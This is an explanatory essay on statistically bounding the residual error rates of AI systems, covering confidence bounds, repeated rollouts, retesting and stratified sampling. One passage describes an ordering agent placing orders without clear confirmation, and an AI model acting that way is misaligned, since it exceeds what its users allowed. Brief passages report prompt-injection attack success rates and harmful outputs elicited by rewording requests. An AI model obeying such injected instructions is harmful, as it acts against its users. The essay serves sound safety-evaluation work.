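# Bounding the residual error rates of AI systems on rare and adversarial inputs

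## What a residual error rate is and why it is hard to measure

The residual error rate of an AI system is the probability that a particular failure still occurs after developers have tried to remove it. When developers find a fault in a model, such as dangerous advice or insecure code, they usually train it further on corrected behaviour until the fault stops appearing in tests. This makes the fault rare but seldom impossible, because large language models produce text by sampling from probabilities, and further training lowers the probability of a bad output, but usually not to zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs so unlikely that testers almost never see them will still occur once the public uses the model on a large scale.

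In an invented example, developers find that their dictation system writes an answer to about 1 in 100 spoken questions, such as "what time does the pharmacy close?", instead of transcribing them. They retrain it and test it on 2,000 new clips of spoken questions, and it transcribes every one. What can they now claim about its error rate?

They can claim an improvement, but not that the failure is gone. At the old rate, 2,000 clips would have produced about 20 failures, and the probability of seeing none would have been roughly 2 in a billion. But a system that still answers 1 question in 10,000 would pass the same test about 82% of the time.

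Even the claim of improvement depends on the failure having been fairly common before the fix. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied a failure that was already rare in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to write code that compares secret tokens using a method whose running time reveals nothing about them, and counted a failure whenever it wrote a plain equality test instead. The original model already failed so rarely that 2,000 rollouts (sampled runs) of either version typically contained no failures, so samples of that size could not show whether the training had helped. Telling the two versions apart took a few hundred thousand rollouts.

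### Failure, grader, distribution, input

A *failure* is an output that breaks a stated requirement. The dictation system's text is required to contain the words spoken, and the failure considered here is one specific breach of that requirement, in which the text responds to the question. A misheard word is a different error with its own rate. Before they start counting, the developers should decide how to classify borderline outputs, such as the question written out with an answer underneath.

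The *grader* is the person, program or model that labels each output as a failure or not. Reichherzer and colleagues could use a parser because a plain equality test has a recognisable form in code. Harmful advice has no such form, so researchers often use another language model to label it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this and warns that such judges make mistakes. Finding no failures in the 2,000 clips therefore means only that the grader recognised none.

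The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs that the system receives in use. Clips that colleagues record in a quiet office form one distribution, and clips from cars and kitchens form another. The same system can have quite different error rates on the two. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often twelve models gave extremely long replies to artificial prompts generated in several ways. The estimates varied substantially with the generation method, so the paper treats each probability as a property of the model *together with* a prompt distribution, not as an estimate of how often the behaviour happens in deployment.

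Finally, a single input can have its own error rate. If the dictation system is given the same clip ten times, it may transcribe the question nine times and answer it once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of an input x, written here as p(x), as the probability that x produces the behaviour. p(x) is always 0 or 1 if the system always gives its most likely output, but it can lie anywhere between if the system samples outputs randomly.

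Much of a model's residual error is on inputs where its chance of failure is close to zero but not zero. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training. When they took only the most likely output for each request, 1.6% of requests got a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 outputs per request, 74.0% got at least one. False alarms could explain some of this increase, because a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 outputs would flag at least one output for 63% of requests even if none were harmful. But the judge used in the study flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't account for most of the gap.

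### Three quantities called "the error rate"

People use "error rate" to mean at least three different things, and a fix can change one without changing the others.

The *average rate* is the mean of p(x) over the deployment distribution, which is the probability that the system fails when run once on an input drawn at random from that distribution. This is the residual error rate proper. Wu and Hilton (2024) define the quantity they estimate this way in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, for models that always give the most likely output.

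The *largest p(x)* is the value for the worst input in a stated set, regardless of how common that input is. It matters because a user who habitually phrases requests that way can see frequent errors even when the average error rate is low.

The *attack success rate* is the chance that an adversary produces the failure within a given number of attempts. It doesn't depend on the deployment distribution, because the adversary picks the inputs. If every attempt uses the same input x and the runs are independent, the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k, where p(x) is the chance of failure on a single run. This rises quickly with k even when p(x) is modest.

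A small example shows how these differ. Suppose that users of the dictation system speak only 1,000 different clips, all equally often. Before the fix, 20 of the clips get an answer half the time and the other 980 never do. The fix stops this for 19 of the 20. Suppose also that somebody who wants false text in the automatic transcript of a meeting knows about the remaining clip and plays it up to five times.

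| Quantity | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Largest p(x) | 50% | 50% |
| Attack success within five attempts | 97% | 97% |

The average error rate has fallen twentyfold, but the adversary would succeed as often as before. A random test of 2,000 clips would find no errors about 37% of the time. The average can also rise without any change to the model. If the bad clip becomes a catchphrase and grows from 1 in 1,000 of the questions to 1 in 20, the average rate rises to 2.5%. Wu and Hilton worry that very rare bad inputs can become much more common when the distribution shifts, especially when an adversary chooses the shift.

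The toy example packs all the failures into a few inputs, which is realistic for some kinds of failure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on school arithmetic problems, varying the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b (run at low reasoning effort) came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On different problems, a single value accounted for 86% of another model's failures and 81% of the third's. The study's design favours this result, because the researchers scored a majority vote over repeated answers, which filters out random slips, and left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to analyse. The concentration is therefore well supported for repeatable mistakes that are frequent enough to study, but less so for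 the very rarest ones.

In a looser parallel from medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that supplying clean evidence cut the mean rate of high-risk errors per question from 12.0% to 2.6%. Several questions had rates above 60%, but those rates are averages over six test conditions, some without the evidence. The rates also seem to be shares of the 34 models tested rather than p(x) for any one model. The results suggest, but do not establish, that a few questions keep high error rates even when the mean falls.

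Finding the worst input is hard partly because similar inputs can look safe. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated p(x) for the model Phi-4 at about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording would reasonably have concluded that the model was safe on that request.

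Attack success rates depend on the number of attempts allowed, which is often left out when the rates are discussed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in material that a model processes. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The two models therefore differ by a factor of ten at 15 attempts, but they would look similar if GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate were compared with Opus 5's 15-attempt rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about relative safety rest on mismatched comparisons of attack success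 rates.

If the fifteen attempts in the Sol figures were independent and each had a 3.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time, well above the observed 20.0%. The most likely explanation is that attempts succeed often against some targets and hardly ever against others, in which case neither 3.1% nor 20.0% describes a typical target.

### Estimates and bounds

Whichever quantity the developers care about, a test gives them only a sample, and they can report the result in different ways. A *point estimate* is a single best guess. For the clean run of 2,000 clips, the obvious one is zero. An *upper confidence bound* is a value computed from the test data that falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of repeated tests, such as 5%. For the clean run, it is about 0.15%. A *lower confidence bound* is a value that falls above the true rate in at most that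 share of tests, and for the clean run it is zero. If there had been three failures, the point estimate would be 0.15%, with a lower bound near 0.04% and an upper bound near 0.39%.

Developers deciding whether to deploy a system need the upper bound on its error rate, because they have to know whether the rate is low enough, and a point estimate of zero is compatible with rates they would never accept. Such estimates are still reported as results. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study of scheming that found no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts of one model, and an OpenAI system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that gives a share of 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

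Lower bounds matter when a team wants to justify delaying a release, because it has to show that the error rate is at least a certain value. If the system fails half the time on even one input, the largest p(x) is at least one half, no matter how few failures random testing found.

Upper bounds also have a drawback, because they err on the high side by design. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that overestimates raise false alarms and send auditing effort to the wrong places, while underestimates miss real failures. Jones and colleagues regard underestimates as the safety problem, since they give developers a false sense of security. If the failure is a stray sentence that the user deletes, a point estimate may be good enough. For anything worse, it seems right to treat underestimates as the more serious error. The bound accounts only for chance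 variation in the sample, not for a grader that misses failures or for test clips unlike the real ones.

### Why volume matters

Suppose the dictation system receives 10 million clips of spoken questions every day. It would fail on 15,000 of them at an average failure rate of 0.15%, and on 100 at a rate of 0.001%. The clean test of 2,000 clips does not establish which rate is correct, because a system would have no failures on such a test 98% of the time at the lower rate and still about 5% of the time at the higher one.

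Differences between models that ordinary tests miss can become visible over millions of questions. Kim and colleagues found that two models, each more than 99.9% accurate on the same family of arithmetic problems, had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%. Over 10 million questions, those rates would produce 2,540 and 6,140 failures. The researchers estimate that measuring a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about 10 million runs. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day.

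For failures where even one is too many, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one failure among n inputs, rather than the daily count. Jones and colleagues call this chance the *aggregate risk* and calculate it as 1 minus the product of (1 − p(x)) over all n inputs. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That makes one failure a day on average, and about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk can be high even when no individual p(x) is. In such cases, preventing failures on the worst inputs would not help much. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a larger case, in which more than a billion users run AI agents continuously and even one-in-a-billion failures could become numerous.

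Different kinds of evidence bear on different quantities. Random tests, purpose-built test sets and records of deployed systems help estimate the average rate, and deployment records also capture some real attacks. Reweighted sampling can estimate either the average rate or p(x) for a chosen input. Extrapolation is used mostly to predict the largest p(x) among many more inputs than anyone has tested, and the aggregate risk that follows from it. Adversarial search measures attack success and gives a lower bound on the largest p(x). A mathematical certificate can give an upper bound on the largest p(x) or on attack success, within a stated set of inputs and under stated assumptions.

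## Random tests: what a count of failures proves

The most direct evidence about a residual error rate is a count of failures on random inputs from the deployment distribution. The dictation system, for example, had no failures in 2,000 clips. The 0.15% bound from that run requires suitable clips and a reliable grader, which are part of building the test set. It also requires that the clips were drawn independently and that the developers fixed the number of clips in advance. Developers can easily break either of the last two conditions without noticing.

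### The bound from a clean test

A system that fails on a share p of inputs gets through one random input without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent inputs with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 2,000 clips, the exact formula gives 0.1497% and the rule of three gives 0.15%.

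Medicine has used the rule for decades, because drug trials often end without any cases of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Regulatory guidance also applies the rule to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, which can overstate how common they are. The rule gives 3/n, the highest rate that the trial failed to rule out, and in a small trial that is high regardless of the true rate.

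The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this system's rate is below 0.15%. Suppose a company tests 100 candidate versions, 90 bad ones with a true rate of 0.15% and 10 good ones with a rate of 0.001%. Four or five of the bad versions would pass with no failures, along with nearly all of the good ones, so almost a third of the versions that passed would be bad.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a given failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists the results: 299 trials for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, 29,956 for 0.01% and 299,572 for 0.001%. At five seconds a clip, 300,000 clips come to more than 400 hours of speech, and a person or a program has to grade every transcript.

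Kaur compared these figures with eight public test suites for language models, the largest of which has 2,100 items. A run with no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%. That is useful evidence against a failure rate of 1% but hardly any against a rate of 0.01%, since a model with that rate would pass 94.9% of the time. Kaur also argues that no feasible test of this kind can provide useful evidence about failure rates below a certain level, taking 100,000 trials as an illustrative limit. That limit depends heavily on what a trial costs. Reichherzer and colleagues ran more trials than that with a small model and a parser as grader, but the limit looks more realistic if an expert has to read every output.

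Published bounds also differ in their confidence level. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses one-sided 90% bounds, for which a clean test gives about 2.3/n instead of 3/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses two-sided 99% intervals, which split the permitted error between the two ends and give about 5.3/n. For the same clean 2,000 clips, the first method would give 0.12% and the second 0.26%.

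### When the test finds failures

If the test finds x failures, the same reasoning works with "x or fewer failures" in place of "no failures". The *Clopper-Pearson* upper bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934, is the value of p at which a test would produce x or fewer failures only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to x

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. When x = 0, only one term is left, and the equation becomes the zero-failure equation. For larger x there is no simple formula, but the solution is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which standard software can compute.

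| Failures | Observed rate in 2,000 clips | Upper 95% bound | Clips needed for a bound of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.15% | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.24% | about 3,160 |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.31% | about 4,200 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.39% | about 5,170 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.52% | about 7,010 |
| 10 | 0.50% | 0.85% | about 11,300 |

After the first failure, the developers would need over 50% more clips to make the same claim. Nazeri and colleagues ran a single prompt many times and plotted how the bounds changed. They saw no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) and four at 1.0, where the bounds jumped as the harmful outputs appeared. Repeated runs of one prompt are independent because each starts afresh, but they bound only p(x) for that prompt at that setting, not the average rate.

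Small failure counts leave a wide range between the lower and upper bounds on the true failure rate. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to the user's state, reports 3 safety failures in 90 cases for Claude. The two-sided 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.69% to 9.43%.

A team can use both ends of the interval by allowing for an undecided result. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) does this in an audit of decision rules with an error limit of 5%. It counts the limit as kept if the upper bound is at most 5%, as broken if the lower bound is above 5%, and as undetermined otherwise. Suppose the dictation team did the same with a limit of 0.1%. Its test of 2,000 clips could not show that the system kept the limit, because even with no failures the two-sided upper bound is 0.18%. Six or more failures would show that the system broke the limit, and five or fewer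 would leave the result undetermined. A team can work this out beforehand and avoid running a test that cannot show what it needs to show.

### The dispute over normal-approximation error bars

Papers on language models often use a different kind of error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended standard errors based on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. If a share f of n answers are failures, the standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), and the 95% interval is f plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This was a clear improvement on most reports of test scores at the time, which had no error bars.

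Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that these intervals are too narrow for small tests. They simulated test results for systems whose true success rates they had set, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. They also pointed out that if a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

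The drop from 95% to 92.5% was small because the simulation spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so few of them were close to zero. The drop is far larger for rare failures. If the dictation system's true rate is 0.01%, about 82% of tests with 2,000 clips will contain no failures and so give an interval from 0 to 0. The "95%" interval then contains the true rate only about 18% of the time. Miller's adjusted formula for related questions doesn't help, because it adds up deviations from the mean score, which are all zero when a test has no failures.

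The two sides disagree less than the later paper's title suggests. Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for tests with thousands. But when the failure rate is near zero, the approximation needs a reasonable number of *failures*, not just many questions, and a test with thousands of questions may have none. At a rate of 0.001%, it takes a million clips to get ten failures on average.

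Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary. They recommend either the Wilson score interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely before the test. For the 2,000 clips with no failures, the choice hardly matters, since the two-sided upper limits are 0.19% for Wilson and 0.18% for the other two. Clopper-Pearson still seems the best default for a safety claim, because it never misses the true rate more often than stated and any extra width is on the cautious side. The Bayesian interval here starts at 0.0013%, so it excludes a true rate of 0.001%, although a test with no failures is no evidence against a rate that low. Reporting only the upper bound avoids this problem.

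### The chance of passing

Before paying for a test, a team needs to know how likely the system is to pass it. If the system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing a zero-failure test of 2,000 clips is (1 − p)^2000. That chance reaches 80% only if p is about 0.011% or lower, which is about 13 times better than the 0.15% that the test can establish. A system with a rate of 0.05%, well within the target, would fail the test 63% of the time.

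The same ratio applies to larger tests. A test of 300,000 clips with no failures would show a failure rate below 0.001%. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the system would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 1.3 million.

Teams can give a good system a better chance of passing by planning a larger test that tolerates a few failures. With 5,170 clips and up to three failures allowed, the bound is still 0.15%, but a system with a true rate of 0.044% passes 80% of the time. To have the same chance of passing the zero-failure test, a system would need a failure rate a quarter as high. The larger test needs about two and a half times as many clips, but it is usually the better plan if developers doubt that the true rate is far below the target.

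### Comparing versions and models

The developers will also want to say how much the fix helped. If the old rate was exactly 1%, a bound of 0.15% on the new rate means the fix reduced it by a factor of at least 6.7. But the old rate is also an estimate, say from a test of 2,000 other clips with 20 failures. The observed ratio of the new rate to the old is then zero, and the usual formula for a confidence interval around a ratio doesn't work. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* argues that no events in one group and a moderate number in the other can be clear evidence of a difference, so it is unreasonable to conclude that the sample was too small, as medical researchers often do in this position.

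The 20 failures are enough to bound the ratio. If the two versions failed equally often, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either test, and the chance of all 20 occurring in the old version's test would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If the old version fails r times as often as the new one, each failure comes from the old version with probability r/(r + 1). Setting (r/(r + 1))^20 equal to 0.05 gives r ≈ 6.2, so the developers can claim at least a sixfold reduction with 95% confidence. The true reduction might be a thousandfold, but 20 failures are too few to establish that.

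The evidence that a fix worked is much weaker when the old version had few failures. If the fix changed nothing and both tests were the same size, three failures would all fall in the first test 1 time in 8. A clean second test is significant at the 5% level only if the first had at least five failures. An apparent increase in failures can also be due to chance. *PresenceBench* found 6 safety failures in 72 cases under one set of instructions and 1 in 72 without them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116), and its interval ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points.

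If two models both pass their tests without a failure, the results can't show which one fails less often. If one model fails on 0.01% of clips and another on 0.001%, there is about an 80% chance that both will pass a 2,000-clip test. If the worse model passes a test of 20,000 clips and the better one a test of 2,000, the worse model will even have the better bound, 0.015% against 0.15%, only because its test was larger.

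Ranking models by failure rate takes larger tests than bounding a single rate, because it requires observing failures. Kaur calculates that a two-sided test at the 5% level needs 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Rates ten times lower require about ten times as many prompts. By the same formula, the two models for which Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614% would need about 53,000 random trials each. In a test of 2,000 trials, even the model with the higher rate would have a 29% chance of showing no failures. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder for both models. When failures are rare, though, this does little to reduce the number of trials needed unless the models tend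 to fail on the same inputs.

### Many rollouts on few prompts

Collecting prompts is often harder than running them, so testers are tempted to run each prompt many times. Suppose the dictation team has only 100 clips, runs each one 20 times and finds no failures in the 2,000 transcripts. The team would be wrong to report 0.15% again, because runs of the same clip tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 of them provide less information than runs of 20 different clips would.

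The standard correction is to divide the total number of rollouts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rollouts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the results of two rollouts of the same prompt. The result is an effective sample size, which equals the number of rollouts if ρ is 0 and the number of prompts if ρ is 1.

Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which applies to whole numbers of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which p(x) varies from prompt to prompt along a beta distribution. For the 100 clips the two methods compare as follows:

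| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 690 | 0.43% | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 190 | 1.6% | 0.83% |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The shortcut overstates the bound by almost a factor of two at ρ = 0.5. The bigger problem is that the team doesn't know which row to use. They would have to estimate ρ from whether failures cluster on the same prompts, and the test produced no failures. Depending on ρ, the bound could be anywhere from 0.15% to 3.0%.

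The safe course is to count prompts. None of the 100 clips failed in any of its 20 rollouts, so with 95% confidence, at most 3.0% of clips would fail at least once in 20 rollouts. The average failure rate per rollout can't be higher than that share, so it is also at most 3.0%, whatever ρ is. If the team can run 2,000 different clips once each and none fails, the bound is 20 times lower for the same number of rollouts.

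Extra rollouts do help measure p(x) for individual prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single run matched the majority result 92.5% of the time. But the majority result is a poor guide to rare failures. A prompt that fails in 5% of runs will almost always be safe in most of the 20 runs, and it has a 36% chance of being safe in all of them.

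The unit of counting can matter even in published results. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged worse than a fixed refusal. Counting by prompt gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an automated evaluation method raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false alarm rate. Counting each component separately in each operating regime gives 0 in 54 and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive only, which seems right.

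Correlation can also arise between prompts, for example when several clips come from one speaker or one script. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured its effect on school arithmetic problems generated from templates. A score based on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation was about 0.74 between variants of one template but about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software repository, so no single value of ρ suits every test.

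Qiu also shows that a team can handle an unknown correlation by estimating it from other data. Widening the intervals with a value of ρ from a separate pilot restored their coverage to between 93% and 98%. Resampling templates within the ten-template test reached only 85% coverage, because ten templates contain too little information about how templates differ. The dictation team could likewise estimate ρ from the old version, which failed often enough to show a pattern.

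Such a value may not carry over to rarer failures. When Qiu counted a problem as failed only if all 16 attempts were wrong, the pilot estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61, and the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time in the ten-template design.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The formulas assume that the team chose the number of trials beforehand. If the team instead aims for a bound of 0.15% and, after each failure, tests more clips until the bound is back at the target, it would pass the system after about 2,000 clips with no failures, 3,160 with one, 4,200 with two or 5,170 with three. A system with a true failure rate of 0.15% would pass any one of these checks only 5% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the four about 11% of the time.

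A team that keeps testing until it gets 2,000 clips in a row without a failure, and reports only that run, has proved almost nothing, because any system that sometimes succeeds will eventually produce such a run. A system with a true failure rate of 0.15% needs about 12,700 clips on average.

The remedy is to plan the checks in advance and divide the 5% between them. With two checks at 2.5% each, the developers could pass the system if the first 2,460 clips contain no failures, or if the first 3,710 contain no more than one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a similar two-stage design, in which every case left undetermined after 2,000 draws was run again with 10,000. Each stage has a 2.5% chance of wrongly counting a limit as kept, so the total stays within 5%. Stopping early to *reject* a system needs no correction, because it gives a bad system no extra chance to pass.

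### Patching and retesting until the system passes

In practice, developers usually respond to a failed test by patching the system and testing it again. Suppose each patch removes the failures they saw but leaves the overall rate at 0.15%, and each test uses 2,000 fresh clips. The system then has a 5% chance of passing in each round, a 23% chance of passing at least once in five rounds and a 40% chance in ten. At a true rate of 0.05%, it would pass within five rounds 90% of the time. If the developers report only the final test, readers will see no failures and a bound of 0.15% in every case.

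The final test can't distinguish a good patch from a lucky sample, and the developers stopped at this version because it passed. The earlier rounds therefore matter, even though it is reasonable to object that the final version is a different system and, if the patches work, should be judged on its own test. To keep a 95% guarantee over five planned rounds, the developers can allow a 1% chance of error in each. A test of 2,000 clips with no failures then gives a bound of 0.23%, and getting back to 0.15% takes about 3,070 clips per round. Because this adds only about 1,070 clips per round, there is little excuse for leaving out the number of rounds.

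Retesting on the same clips is much worse. If the old version failed on 20 of 2,000 clips and the developers trained the system on those 20, the new version might pass all 2,000 only because it had memorized 20 transcripts. Its failure rate on new clips could still be 1%.

### Bounding many failure modes at once

Developers usually worry about more than one kind of failure. The dictation system might also obey spoken commands, translate when it should transcribe, or leave out swear words. If a team tests for 20 such failures separately and computes a 95% bound for each, every bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the tests are independent and every true rate is just above the bound that a test with no failures would give, the chance that at least one bound is too low is about 64%.

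The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of failure modes. With 20 modes, each bound gets an error allowance of 0.25%, and a clean test of 2,000 clips gives a bound of 0.30% instead of 0.15%. The bound grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of modes, so even 1,000 modes would raise it only to 0.50%.

If the team checks the same clips for all 20 failures and finds none, it can bound the rate of clips with *any* of the failures at 0.15%. No single failure can be more common than that, so the bound applies to all 20 rates at once with no correction, and it is tighter than the 0.30% from dividing the allowance. The advantage disappears if one of the failures is common. If ten clips show unwanted translation and there are no other failures, the bound on the combined rate is 0.85%, while the divided allowance still gives 0.30% for each of the other 19 failures. The team should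 choose its method before it sees the results.

The same caution applies to comparisons. *PresenceBench* found 6 failures against 1 in one safety comparison, with a p-value of 0.116. It then adjusted for the other safety comparisons in the study, using a procedure that multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons and each larger one by a successively smaller number. The adjusted p-value was 0.579.

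A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate in a small group of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups such as age bands too, with the size of the subgroup as n. If 200 of the 2,000 clips are recordings of children, and none of those 200 failed, the upper bound for children is 1.5%, which is higher than the average rate the developers set out to fix.

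## Building and grading the test set

The bound of 0.15% from 2,000 clips without a failure is only as reliable as the clips and the grader. When failures are rare, a small mistake in either can change the result by more than the failure rate itself.

### Which sets to build

The easiest set to build after a fix consists of the *known failures*, such as the 20 clips that the old dictation system answered. It shows whether the fix has held. Programmers do the same when they fix a bug. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a set of coding problems taken from real bug reports, each with tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed.

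One run of each clip is not enough if the system samples its outputs. If p(x) was 10% for each of the 20 clips, the *unfixed* system would pass about 18 of them on a second run. The developers should therefore run each clip many times on both versions. Twenty-nine clean runs of a clip rule out a p(x) of 10% with 95% confidence. The set is also worth rerunning after every later change. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) reviewed test conversations with a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, and found several faults in a fresh batch that earlier fixes should have removed.

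*Close variants* of the known failures show whether the fix has generalised. For the dictation system, these could be the same question in other voices or other questions about opening hours. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes sets of variants built from single errors. One model, asked which of two events happened second, named the first. The researchers generated more questions in that form, and three models failed on over 85% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number, and it made the same mistake on 20% of generated problems whose answer was a prime number. Neither figure is an average error rate in use, and a clean result on variants covers only the kinds of variation the testers thought of.

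To estimate the average error rate, the developers need a fresh random sample of real inputs, usually from recorded traffic. They may also want extra inputs from rare groups, which a random sample would barely include.

The last set, which is easy to forget, contains *inputs where the suppressed behaviour is correct*. It tests whether the fix has gone too far. For example, somebody might dictate "What time does the pharmacy close? Six o'clock." The transcript should include the answer because the speaker gave it, but a system trained hard against answering questions might leave it out. If 5% of clips contain a spoken answer and the system drops 2% of those answers, it damages 1 clip in 1,000, and a test made only of plain questions would miss this. Zhang and colleagues describe a real ordering agent that had been placing orders without clear confirmation. After the fix, it could fail to place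 an order that the customer had explicitly confirmed.

### Weighting the rare groups

Results from a heavily sampled group need weights before they can contribute to an average. If group h makes up a share w_h of real use and fails at a rate p_h, the average rate is

p = Σ w_h p_h, summing over all groups

Statisticians call this a *stratified* estimate. Take a case where 1% of spoken questions begin with the name of a voice assistant, and the developers suspect that these "addressed" questions cause most of the remaining failures. A random test of 2,000 clips would include only about 20 of them. The developers instead test 1,000 addressed questions and 1,000 ordinary ones, and find 10 failures among the addressed questions and none among the others. The estimate is

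0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.01%

The unweighted failure rate, 10 in 2,000 or 0.5%, would have been fifty times too high. But the weighted estimate depends on accurate weights, and it doubles if addressed questions actually make up 2% of use.

The upper bound, however, is worse than the 0.15% from a clean random test of the same size. With a 2.5% chance allowed that each group's bound is wrong, the bounds are 1.83% for addressed questions and 0.37% for ordinary ones, and their weighted sum is 0.38%. Almost all of that sum comes from the ordinary questions, because the team tested only 1,000 of them. Lowering it to 0.15% would take about 2,800 clean ordinary clips. Sampling a rare group heavily is a good way to learn about that group, but it does little to lower the bound on the average unless the sample from the common group is also large.

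Neyman allocation, which *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applies to human labels, is a standard rule for dividing a fixed number of clips among groups. It makes each group's sample proportional to w_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)), so large groups and groups with variable results get more clips. If the true rates are 1% for addressed questions and 0.01% for the rest, the rule assigns 183 of 2,000 clips to addressed questions, which is nine times their share of use but far fewer than 1,000.

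The rule requires knowing in advance the failure rates that the test is meant to find. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates them from a pilot of ten outputs per group and adds half an error to each count, so ten clean outputs give an estimated error rate of 4.5%. Without the adjustment, the estimate would be zero and the rule would give that group no further samples. This works for common errors, but when failures are rare, a pilot of ten will nearly always be clean in every group, and the rule then allocates samples in proportion to group size. The old version's failures are probably a better guide to where the extra clips should go.

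### Why the clips behind a fix cannot bound what remains

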